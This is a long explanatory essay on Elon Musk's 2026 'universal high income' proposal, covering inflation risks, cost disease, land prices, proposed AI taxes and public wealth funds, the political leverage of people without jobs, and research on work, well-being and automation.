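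Even if the government got the total amount of the checks exactly right, only the average price would stay level, and some prices could still rise. Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, replied to Musk that with a high income check "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle".

In a neighborhood with 100 apartments and 120 households that want to live there, the rent settles at the level where 20 households give up and go elsewhere. If all 120 receive $17,300 more, they bid up the rent until 20 give up again, because there are still only 100 apartments. Landlords collect a large part of the checks, and nobody gets better housing.

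Robots could help by building more apartments, and where land is plentiful and the rules allow it, competition would keep rents close to the cost of construction. But halving construction costs would not make land cheaper. Where land is scarce or neighbors can block new buildings, buyers may use the savings to pay more for the site.

Earle makes a similar argument about land in Manhattan and Tokyo, and about human attention and status. A better robot can't put more people in the front row of a concert. Henry George, the American economist who wrote *Progress and Poverty* in 1879, blamed landowners for taking much of the gain from technical progress. The Henry George School of Social Science was founded to teach his ideas. In its *What Would Henry George Say?*, the economist Ibrahima Dramé still finds some theoretical merit in Musk's argument, because inflation usually comes from purchasing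 power growing faster than the supply of goods.

Services that people provide in person can also become more expensive for another reason, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966) with the example of a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's time, but their wages have risen enormously because otherwise they would have taken other jobs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As some industries become more productive and raise wages, industries that aren't becoming more productive have to raise wages too, so their costs go up.

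Suppose a carpenter makes ten chairs a day and a barber gives ten haircuts. Each charges $20 apiece and earns $200 a day. New tools then let the carpenter make 20 chairs a day. If chairs still sell for $20, carpenters earn $400, and barbers switch to carpentry until haircuts cost $40. A haircut now costs as much as two chairs instead of one, although a barber still gives ten haircuts a day.

American prices have followed this pattern for decades. Since 2000 the official price index for televisions has fallen by more than 95 percent, partly because statisticians count a better picture as a lower price. The price of hospital services has more than tripled over the same period, and cost disease is one of the reasons.

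Mass automation could reverse the process. If a robot replaces the carpenter, barbers can no longer switch to carpentry for higher pay. The carpenter may become a barber herself, and the extra competition would hold down the price of a haircut. Universal high income would then push it back up. A barber who gets $60,000 a year without working will want much more than $200 for a day's work, unless he enjoys it.

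Musk would reply that robots will cut hair too. He told Diamandis that dexterous, highly intelligent robots would give everyone better medical care than the richest person on Earth has now. If they did, cost disease would persist only in services where customers insisted on a human. Those services would be luxuries, though they could still include a good deal of teaching, child care and entertainment.

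Musk's claim about inflation concerns average prices, so it could hold even if some prices rose while others fell, but the divergence would greatly affect what the checks could buy. Housing accounts for about a third of the consumer price index. If everything else became 20 percent cheaper, housing could cost 40 percent more without changing the index. A family that spends half its budget on rent would then need 10 percent more money to live as before. A retired couple who owned their home outright would need 20 percent less, and their house would be worth more.

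### Bankruptcy and work

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". He would have a strong case if the government borrowed the money. Borrowing $16.2 trillion would increase the American debt by two-fifths in one year, and the Miami Herald's coverage of the proposal cites a warning from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that high public debt is already making economies more fragile. But Musk proposes to create at least some of the money, which risks inflation rather than default. Sanyal's other objection therefore matters more, because he doubts that AI will ever produce goods faster than money and demand grow.

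*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls Musk "almost certainly right" that AI will push prices down but opposes the checks. It argues that they would do harm during the transition, when people need to find new jobs, because some would stay at home instead. If many did, the checks would cause the joblessness they were meant to remedy.

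*Reason* describes the effect of cash on work as a "pretty robust finding". The results from Alaska and the OpenResearch trial are more mixed, but the objection is stronger for a permanent $60,000 payment.

If people worked less, the gap that was supposed to fund the checks would also shrink. A tenth fewer hours might lower output by about 6 percent, because workers' pay makes up about 60 percent of national income. Growth of 20 percent would then fall to 12.8 percent, and the safe payment would drop from $17,300 to about $11,100 before allowing for bank lending.

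### Checks before the goods exist

Checks sent today can't buy goods that won't be produced until next decade. If the government paid everyone $17,300 because it expected 20 percent growth, but output grew by only 3.4 percent while money from other sources grew by the usual 5.7 percent, prices would rise by about 22 percent. To reverse this, the government would have to tax the money back or the Fed would have to drain it by selling bonds. Either would be very unpopular with people who had just lost a fifth of their purchasing power.

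The pandemic was a milder example. The federal government sent adults up to $3,200 each in three rounds, at a time when the economy could not easily produce more. In *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022), Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed estimated that government support, including the checks, may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021.

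For now AI is adding to demand faster than to supply, for example in electricity. According to Fortune (2026), consumers paid 4.6 percent more for electricity in the spring than a year earlier, partly because of data centers, and Goldman Sachs expected electricity costs to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to inflation over the next couple of years.

People who expect abundance may also start spending before it arrives. The Bank for International Settlements paper warned of this, and Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists have made the same argument. Large checks would give people the cash to spend early.

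Economists who doubt Musk's plan disagree about whether AI will produce the extra goods at all. Steve Hanke of Johns Hopkins University told Fortune in April that AI "didn't deliver". AI has improved a great deal since then and economic growth has picked up, but 3.4 percent in one quarter is still far below 20 percent. In *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Krugman allows that large productivity gains are possible but objects to relying on them in advance, which he compares to "counting your digital chickens before they’re hatched". His warning is about interest rates, but it applies more strongly to checks, because the Fed can reverse a rate cut at its next meeting.

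Some of Musk's supporters see the problem too. Brown worries about "the shock of issuing large payments" before supply has expanded, and suggests starting with dividends from a public fund that would grow with automation. Andrew Yang, who campaigned for president on a basic income in 2020, welcomed Musk's post and wants payments as soon as possible, but he expects a high income to come last. The Basic Income Earth Network's *Peter Diamandis promotes Andrew Yang, UBI, and Scott Santens* quotes his timetable: a "brutal" one to three years in which people need a basic income, then three to eight years to build basic services, then abundance.

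In the March interview, Diamandis also expected a lot of "COVID like checks" before deflation arrived. Musk's reply was about the later period, when output would far exceed the money supply. He did not say how to pay for checks before then. Yet he recommended them in his April post as a remedy for unemployment, which he says will come before that period.

A rule could prevent the worst mistakes. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, outlined one in 2016 for a severe slump. Congress would set up a special Treasury account at the Fed, and the Fed alone would decide how much new money to put in it. Congress would then decide how to spend the money, which could include sending it to households. The Fed could add small amounts while inflation was below its target and stop when inflation rose.

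The Fed would still have to judge how much of a rise in output would last. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, argues that central banks can keep their current objectives as AI spreads, but that AI makes it harder to tell temporary swings from permanent changes. Monthly payments that the Fed could adjust would be safer than one large annual check.

Such a rule would base the size of the checks on the economy's capacity, regardless of how much people needed them. With inflation near 4 percent in late 2026, the Fed would put nothing in the account, so an office worker who lost her job to AI this year would get no check even as her rent rose.

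## Summer 2026: who would own the robots and who would pay

If the government can't safely create enough money to support that office worker, somebody has to give up income or property for her. Over the summer of 2026, Musk argued that the problem would be temporary because money would soon stop mattering.

In July, a month after Musk posted a call for checks from the Treasury, *The Economist* published a long interview with him by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. He told her that the most likely outcome by 2036 was an age of abundance in which "anyone can have anything they can think of", unless something like a world war intervened. In CEOInterviews.AI's partial transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also says that humans will probably no longer be in control by then.

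Beddoes asked Musk whether people like him should pay higher taxes and, if not, what everyone else would live on. Musk again said the Treasury should issue checks. *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, a commentary from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, points out an apparent contradiction, since checks are useless if money doesn't matter. The two claims are consistent only if the checks are for the years before 2036.

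### Whether money could stop mattering

"You want money for goods and services," Musk told Beddoes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*. If robots supply more of both than anyone could consume, he reasoned, nobody needs money. Public drinking fountains are already free because there is enough water for everyone who wants a drink. Other goods could be free in the same way only if there were still enough of them at a price of zero.

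Land fails that test. Suppose a lake has room for 200 houses and 5,000 families want to live there. Robots could build 5,000 houses cheaply, but they couldn't lengthen the shore. If the plots were free, a lottery, a waiting list or an official would have to decide which 200 families got them. The Soviet Union kept rents very low, and families waited years for an apartment unless they had connections.

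Energy is different because robots can produce more of it, but people would also find new uses for free electricity, such as heating an outdoor pool all winter or running a thousand AI agents on a whim. A power station that can supply 1,000 megawatts can't meet a demand for 1,500, however cheap its power is. The government could give every household a generous free allowance and charge for anything above it, but electricity would then still have a price.

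The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used the term "positional goods" for things people value partly because others can't have them. A robot can copy a famous painting perfectly, but there is still only one original. Human attention is scarce too. If a popular violin teacher can teach eight pupils a day and 100 want lessons, she has to turn most of them away. An AI might teach better, but some pupils would still want her. If food and clothes cost her nothing, pupils would have to offer her something scarce, such as a week in a lake house, and money makes that kind of trade more convenient.

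Such goods could even become more expensive. Suppose every household spends $40,000 a year on things robots can make and $20,000 on land and other things they can't. If the first group becomes free and every household spends the $40,000 it saves on the same fixed supply of scarce goods, the price of those goods triples. People would need money for fewer kinds of things than they do today, but whether they could live by a lake would still depend on how much they had.

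Prices also guide production. The Mises Institute's commentary argues that more complex production makes money more essential, because businesses need prices to compare costs. A company wiring a factory with copper doesn't know whether a hospital needs the metal more, but a high price gives it a reason to consider aluminum. The institute's namesake, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, argued in 1920 that planners could not make such choices sensibly without market prices.

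A very capable AI might do the planning without a market, but it would still use prices, even if households never saw them. To use copper well, for example, it would have to calculate how much one extra ton would add to the value of output, a number mathematicians call a shadow price. It would also have to learn what people wanted most, and giving everybody a budget to spend is a simple way to find out.

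Musk could be right that many everyday goods will become as cheap as tap water. His stronger claim, that money will become irrelevant, would hold only if nothing were scarce or if people were willing to let someone other than the buyer decide who gets what.

### When the income goes to owners

Suppose ten people live in a village where one owns the factory and the other nine work in it. The factory produces $500,000 worth of goods a year. The workers earn $300,000 in total, or about $33,300 each, and the owner keeps $200,000. Robots then replace all nine workers and double the output. Ignoring the cost of the robots, the owner now gets $1 million and the workers get nothing, although the village's average income has doubled.

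The village could easily afford to help them. Paying all ten people $33,300 each would take a third of the new output. If output grew tenfold instead, to $5 million, it would take less than 7 percent. The owner has to give up a smaller share as output grows, but still has to agree or be forced.

Ownership in the United States is less concentrated than in the village, partly because many workers have pension savings. But Federal Reserve data show that the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the corporate shares held by households, while the poorer half own about 1 percent. If wages disappeared and the law stayed the same, most of the income from machines would go to people who are already rich.

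Beddoes asked Musk who would own the robots, and he replied that it would be conceited to imagine controlling an AI far more intelligent than himself. In *The billionaire who did away with money*, an essay in the Marxist journal *Historical Materialism*, Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) complain that this answered a different question. Musk's reply may be true of 2036, but it doesn't settle who owns the machines in 2027. Bellofiore and Vertova also argue that Musk confuses the ability to produce something with the right to have it. The world already grows enough food for everyone, but people still go hungry because they can't pay for it.

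Musk's remarks about his own fortune support part of their case. In the conversation with Diamandis, he said the figure "just represents some percentage ownership in companies that I built", as quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*. He told Beddoes that his wealth gives him control over the direction of those companies for a while. Control would still be valuable if every consumer good were free, because somebody would have to decide whether the robots built hospitals or rockets to Mars.

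Musk takes his picture of the future partly from Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people who don't need to work. Banks was a socialist, and Bellofiore and Vertova note that the society in his novels has no wage labor or private property as we understand it. Musk has adopted Banks's idea of abundance but hasn't said whether he would also accept a society without shareholders.

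Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor who also expects AI to replace most jobs, replied on X that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He linked to his 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, where he warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else became less secure. In the essay, which Lichtenberg quotes, he says the outcome depends on whether politicians are prepared to deal with the "severe redistribution problem" that unchecked capitalism could cause. Khosla has invested heavily in AI, so he has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

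### Taxing the companies that gain

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. He suggests paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets). He expects fast growth to create the tax base, as it does in the village, but he doesn't give a tax rate.

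Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures depending on how high unemployment gets. At about 5 percent, the government would offer training grants, wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, and bigger investment accounts for citizens. At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance. Basic income and new taxes would come only with unprecedented unemployment, and Anthropic says it is less certain what would work then.

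"Relevant companies" is hard to define. If an insurer uses Claude to replace its clerks, Congress could tax Anthropic, the insurer or both. If competition keeps AI cheap, the developer may make little profit, and the gain will go to the insurer or to its customers through lower premiums. A capital gains tax would cover the profit at any company where it raised the share price. But investors pay the tax only when they sell, and under American law their heirs never pay it on gains made before the owner died.

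Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI now. In *Warren for TIME* (2026), she proposes an excise tax on data centers' energy use, a wealth tax, and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains. She would spend the money on health care, education, guaranteed jobs and unemployment insurance, and does not propose universal checks.

Warren argues that the tax code already rewards companies for replacing people. An employer that pays a clerk $60,000 also owes $4,590 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, but owes no payroll tax on software. The bias is real, but removing it wouldn't save many jobs if the software cost a sixth as much as the clerk.

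An energy tax is hard to dodge because electricity meters are reliable. But a company would pay the same rate per kilowatt-hour whether its data center was used to find new medicines or to replace clerks, and the revenue would shrink as chips became more efficient. Companies could also avoid the tax by building data centers in other countries. Musk hopes to put data centers in orbit, where they would use solar power, so Congress would have to write the law to cover them.

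Representatives Sara Jacobs and Greg Casar have proposed an excise tax on major AI companies that would rise automatically with unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that the revenue would create jobs in construction, child care and elder care. Because the increase would be automatic, workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to agree on one during a crisis. But the official unemployment rate falls when people give up looking for work, so the tax could fall just as their job losses became permanent. Anthropic's plan has the same weakness, although the company says governments should also watch wages and the share of people in the labor force.

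Any of these taxes would make automation more expensive. Ioana Marinescu, the economist who studied Alaska's dividend, considers this an advantage because slower adoption would give workers time to find other jobs (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). Slower adoption would also delay the abundance that is supposed to pay for everyone's income.

### Giving the public a share

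Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has become less supportive of cash payments. In 2024 he proposed "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of the computing power behind a future AI model. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him as saying people could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In 2026 he said he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

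OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The company describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". They also include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, The Decoder reports.

AI companies would seed the fund with their own shares, so their existing shareholders would pay. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) cites industry estimates that each company might donate between 1 and 5 percent. OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion in June, so 5 percent of it would have been about $42.5 billion, or $124 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that a year, each person would get about $6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes OpenAI's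 talks with the administration as very preliminary and reports a hope that other AI developers would give similar stakes.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. If the law covered SpaceX, Musk would have to separate xAI from the rocket business and hand over half of xAI's shares. Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent a year would give everyone more than $1,000.

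Sanders's office also says that the companies would bear any loss in their value, not the government. This is misleading. The government would have no bill to pay, but the fund would own shares, so the public's wealth and future payments would shrink. Many AI companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell stock to raise the 5 percent. If it sold that much every year, after ten years it would own about 60 percent of its original shares. That would be fine if share prices rose quickly, but if the AI boom failed, the payments would fall at the same time as people lost their jobs.

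Critics of the bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. A tax on existing shares is hard to avoid by moving afterwards. But founders could start the next AI company in another country, and investors would demand higher returns in case Congress imposed a similar tax again.

A public stake works much like a tax. If the government owns 20 percent of a company and never sells, it receives 20 percent of every dividend, as it would from a 20 percent tax on dividends. A future Congress could quickly cut the tax, but ending the public stake would require selling the shares or giving them away.

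Shares can also carry votes. Sanders wants a seven-member commission to use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public. OpenAI's plan leaves open whether the government would vote. The government would gain a financial interest in whether to limit a model's release, as Axios points out, because stopping a dangerous product would reduce the public's income.

The Trump administration has not agreed on who would benefit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put AI shares into Trump Accounts, according to Fortune (2026). Congress created these investment accounts for children in 2025. A baby born this year could benefit when she turns 18 in 2044, but a childless clerk who loses her job now would get nothing from them.

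The Fulcrum published an argument for a larger and more permanent fund. The government would sell ten-year bonds and invest the proceeds for a decade. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and earned 7 percent, it would gain $30 billion a year, or $88 per person. If the investments fell by 30 percent, it would still owe $1 trillion but have only $700 billion to repay it.

### Land, and a country that doesn't own the AI companies

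If the gains from AI end up in land prices, a tax on AI companies will miss them. Henry George proposed taxing land, and the Henry George School of Social Science notes in its response to Musk that George also defended paying citizens a dividend from the rising value of land.

A land value tax applies to the plot and ignores the buildings on it, so it doesn't discourage construction. Owners also can't avoid it by moving the land to another country. If a plot brings in $10,000 a year in rent before tax and buyers expect a 5 percent return, they will pay $200,000 for it. If the government then charges 5 percent of the price each year, the price falls to $100,000, where the rent covers $5,000 in tax and a $5,000 return. The tenant still pays $10,000, because the tax doesn't reduce the supply of land.

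Whoever owns a plot when the tax is announced loses half its value. That is acceptable to people who think landowners did nothing to earn that value, but the owner may be a retired nurse with no other savings. Assessors would also have to estimate what each plot would be worth without its building. If AI's owners spent their profits on data centers instead of land, the tax would not collect much of the gain.

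Britain has a different problem, because the largest AI companies are American. Jason Stockwood, the minister for investment, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the country would need to "soft-land those industries that go away". He suggested "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong learning, and had earlier floated taxing technology companies to pay for it. Rogelberg reported that the government was weighing the idea. Stockwood's remarks did not include an amount or a plan.

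Britain already has a 2 percent tax on the revenue that large digital companies earn from British users. It raised around £800 million in the year to March 2025, or about £12 for each resident. A substantial basic income would need a much broader tax, and a country without large AI companies of its own would also have to collect it from foreign companies whose governments might retaliate.

None of the American proposals would come close to a high income at present values:

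| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Revenue per American per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: capital gains tax, 10 points higher | Investors who sell at a profit | Everyone, through UBI | $440 |
| Warren: data center energy, 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | Data center companies | Workers and patients, through public programs | $50 |
| Altman: 5% of AI companies' shares | Existing shareholders | Everyone, through a fund | $100 |
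| Sanders: 50% of AI companies' shares | Existing shareholders | Everyone, through a fund | $1,020 |
| George: 1% of land value | Landowners | Everyone, through a dividend | $730 |

The rates for Amodei, Warren and George are illustrations. The figures are based on $1.5 trillion a year in taxable capital gains, data centers that use twice as much electricity as in 2023, and land worth $30 trillion before the tax. They are calculated as if nobody changes their behavior to avoid paying. The figures for the shares are based on Sanders's valuation and a 5 percent payout.

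On the same assumptions, a fund would need about $324 trillion to pay every adult $60,000 a year. That is 23 times the combined value of the largest AI companies implied by Sanders's estimate. These sums would grow if AI made the economy much richer. Until then, they could help people who have lost their jobs, but could not pay for Musk's high income for everyone.

### Whether people without jobs could defend their payments

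Workers can stop production, which gives them power that doesn't depend on elections. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied General Motors factories in Flint, Michigan. The company recognized their union after six weeks because it couldn't make cars without them. People who live on checks from a robot economy couldn't do this, because the robots would keep working without them.

Governments need workers too, because most of their tax revenue comes from them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. The rulers of such a state have less reason to educate people or listen to them, because its revenue doesn't depend on them. Marinescu similarly fears that the companies that gain most from AI will eventually ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?"

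Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, hopes that self-interest will be part of the answer, because AI companies need customers who can afford their products (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). But suppose ten companies each pay $100 in tax, and the public spends the $1,000 on their products. Each company gets its $100 back but has given away $100 worth of goods. It would have done better to keep the goods, or to have its robots make something its owners wanted. A company with idle factories might gain from the extra customers, but that is an argument for payments during a slump.

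The better reply is that people without jobs can still vote. Retired Americans produce very little, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Alaskans have kept their Permanent Fund dividend for more than 40 years, though they haven't been able to guarantee its size. In 1999 the state government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83 percent said no. But in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022 per person, and the state's highest court upheld the cut.

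Norway's experience also suggests that timing matters. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its voters have kept most of the money in a public fund. People who want lasting rights to AI's income would be wise to secure them while employers still need their labor. If they wait until 2036, as Musk's optimism encourages them to do, they would have much less to bargain with.

Money also affects how much influence each voter has. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American election and owns X, one of the main platforms for political discussion. If wealth became more concentrated, a few owners could spend far more than that to argue against the taxes that supported everyone else.

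Ownership could give people firmer protection than a government check. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, but not when it cuts their benefits. But people can sell what they own. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small number of buyers built fortunes.

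Altman's plan to let people resell computing power could have the same result if they could sell permanent rights to it. A family that sold one month's slice to pay the rent would get another the next month, but a family that sold all its future slices would get no more. The government could ban sales of future slices, but it would also have to stop lenders from taking them as security. Weeks also objects that citizens who rely on a private scheme become dependent on the company that runs it. The law, rather than OpenAI's terms of service, would therefore need to guarantee the right to a slice.

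Both replies depend on humans still being in charge. If Musk is right that they probably won't be in ten years, votes and shares will count only as far as the machines honor them.

### Work and purpose

Musk has doubts about what people would do with themselves, even if the payments arrived and nobody could take them away. At VivaTech in 2024 he asked whether life would have meaning if computers and robots could do everything better. He tentatively answered that people might give AI its meaning. By July 2026 he was more cheerful, and told Beddoes that work would be voluntary, like growing vegetables in a garden.

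Bellofiore and Vertova call free time without company or structure "a Sunday afternoon elevated to a social system". Amodei thinks people can live with deep purpose even if AI is better than everyone at everything. He thinks meaning matters more than income, but says policy can't address it directly beyond giving society time to adapt.

Unemployed people are usually less happy than people with jobs, but that could be because they are also poorer. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann's *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998) followed the same German men over several years and compared their life satisfaction before and after they lost their jobs. Their satisfaction fell much more than the loss of income could explain. Men who lose their jobs may have other troubles at the same time, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of work.

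A randomized experiment by Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues comes closer. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where there was very little work. They gave some refugees a simple part-time job, others the same amount of money without a job, and a control group neither. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) reports that the job improved well-being substantially more than the cash did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

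This is good evidence that people can need something from work besides the wage. But the refugees had lost their homes and communities and had few other ways to fill their days. A retired couple with friends and a garden might get much less from the same job. The experiment also lasted only a couple of months, too short to show whether people would have found purpose elsewhere.

Some of the harm from unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their status had changed from unemployed to retired, but they were no busier than before and not much better off. The life satisfaction of people who retired directly from a job hardly changed.

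In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark similarly found that unemployment hurt men in Britain less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. If nobody expected anyone to work, as in Musk's future, losing a job might therefore hurt much less than it does now. The early years would be harder, because the clerks would be at home while their neighbors still went to work.

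Losing work can still be devastating when everyone around you loses it too. When the textile mill that employed most of the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how people lived. The villagers had far more time to read, but borrowing from the library fell by about half. Their incomes had also collapsed, so we can't infer from the study how they would have behaved on a comfortable allowance. Jahoda later argued that, besides income, a job gives people a structure for the day, regular contact with others, status and a common purpose.

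Lottery winners are better evidence of how financial comfort affects people. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish winners for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). Those with large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. However, most Swedish winners keep working, and those who stop do so by choice. They also live among people who have jobs and are usually free only in the evenings.

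People may need only a little paid work to get its mental health benefits. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde, Senhu Wang and colleagues used British survey data to follow people as they moved into and out of jobs. Going from no job to one of eight hours a week or less reduced the risk of mental health problems by about 30 percent, and longer hours brought no clear further gain. Healthier people may find it easier to get jobs, which could explain some of the difference.

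If the finding holds, sharing out the remaining work would help more people than leaving a few with full-time jobs and the rest with none. In its paper, OpenAI suggests pilot programs for a four-day week at full pay. In a company with 100 people and enough work for 80, everyone could work four days and keep their job. If there were only enough work for 20, each person would still have one eight-hour day a week.

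## Autumn 2026: whether jobs are disappearing

On September 29, 2026, Musk stood beside President Donald Trump outside the West Wing and told reporters that AI and humanoid robots would most likely bring an age of abundance and a universal high income. He said everyone in the world could then have "better medical care than anyone here, including me". A reporter replied, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that "jobs have always changed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

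The reporter had a point, because most Americans under 65 get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. Stanciuc notes that 26.7 million people had no insurance last year. If a robot surgeon cut the price of an operation from $40,000 to $4,000, a receptionist who had lost her job and her insurance would still have to find $4,000. Musk's reply helps her only if she soon gets another job.

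To support it, Musk talked about the buildings once full of people who did calculations by hand. He had told Patel the same story in February to argue that companies without people would beat companies with them. This time he used it to argue that people move on to other work and that nobody wants the old job back. Gulf News (2026) took him to mean that demand for human labor could stay strong during the transition, but none of its quotes from him make so strong a claim.

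History mostly supports the September version. The spreadsheet took over the arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate and how to use the results, and they wanted more calculation once it became cheaper. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerk jobs since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountant jobs.

The clerks and the accountants were not always the same people, though. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators, most of them young women, whose work AT&T mechanized city by city between 1920 and 1940. Women who came of age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years after the change, the operators themselves were less likely to be working,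 and many who did work had lower-paid jobs.

### Why automation has not ended work so far

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this pattern in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks divided between people and machines. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the workers who did it. But it also lowers costs, so the economy produces more and needs more work on the tasks that people still do. Companies also create new tasks, which people usually do at first.

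Suppose production takes ten tasks and each earns a tenth of all income. Workers do six of them and output is $100, so workers earn $60. If a machine takes over one task and output doesn't change, they earn $50. If the machine is cheap enough to raise output to $120, they earn $60 again, because half of $120 is $60. The more tasks machines have taken, the more output has to grow to make up for it:

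| Tasks workers still do | Workers' share of income | Output at which they earn $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | $100 |
| 5 | 50% | $120 |
| 3 | 30% | $200 |
| 1 | 10% | $600 |
| 0 | 0% | No amount is enough |

New tasks make this much easier. If workers lose one task but gain two new ones that only people can do, they have seven tasks out of twelve, or 58 percent, and output has to grow by only 3 percent.

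A mediocre machine can hurt workers more than a highly productive one because it takes over their tasks while adding almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies." Self-checkout tills are a good example.

They estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced the demand for American labor by about half a percent a year, and that new tasks added about as much back. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.7 percent a year, and new tasks restored only half of that. So the balance had shifted against workers before ChatGPT. Still, new work has been important over the long run. David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940.

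The consulting firm McKinsey published a similar forecast on the day Musk spoke. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupations. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, partly because some 85 percent of the growing jobs require a license, degree or other credential. Even if this optimistic forecast is right, millions of people will need something to live on while they retrain.

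### If machines can do the new jobs too

In the task model, workers are protected only as long as they are better than machines at something the economy needs. Korinek and Suh, whose work on scarce land was discussed with the February interview, examine what happens when that stops being true by ranking human tasks by complexity and letting machines work their way up the list. If there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can rise forever. If the list has a top and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if machines free up workers so quickly that too many people compete for the remaining tasks.

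Wages may rise before they collapse. Suppose software drafts 100 contracts a day, but a lawyer has to check each one. Checking is now the slowest step, so a lawyer who can do it becomes more valuable than before. Once the software can also check contracts, no client has to pay her more than the software costs. High pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that its jobs are safe.

If a clerk processes ten insurance claims an hour for $30 and a machine processes the same ten for $6, her employer has no reason to pay her more than $6. If the cost of the machine then halves every year, that limit falls to 75 cents after three years. Wherever the minimum wage is higher than that, she will have no job. In Restrepo's model of full automation, wages approach the cost of the computing power that would do the same work, and workers' share of national income shrinks toward zero.

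The best-known reply uses David Ricardo's 1817 principle of comparative advantage. In *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people can keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour on an AI server can produce either $500 worth of drug design or one set of company accounts. A bookkeeper needs ten hours to do the same accounts. If every server is busy, using one for the accounts means giving up $500 worth of drug design. It therefore makes sense to pay the bookkeeper up to $500 for the job, or $50 an hour, even though the server is ten times as fast.

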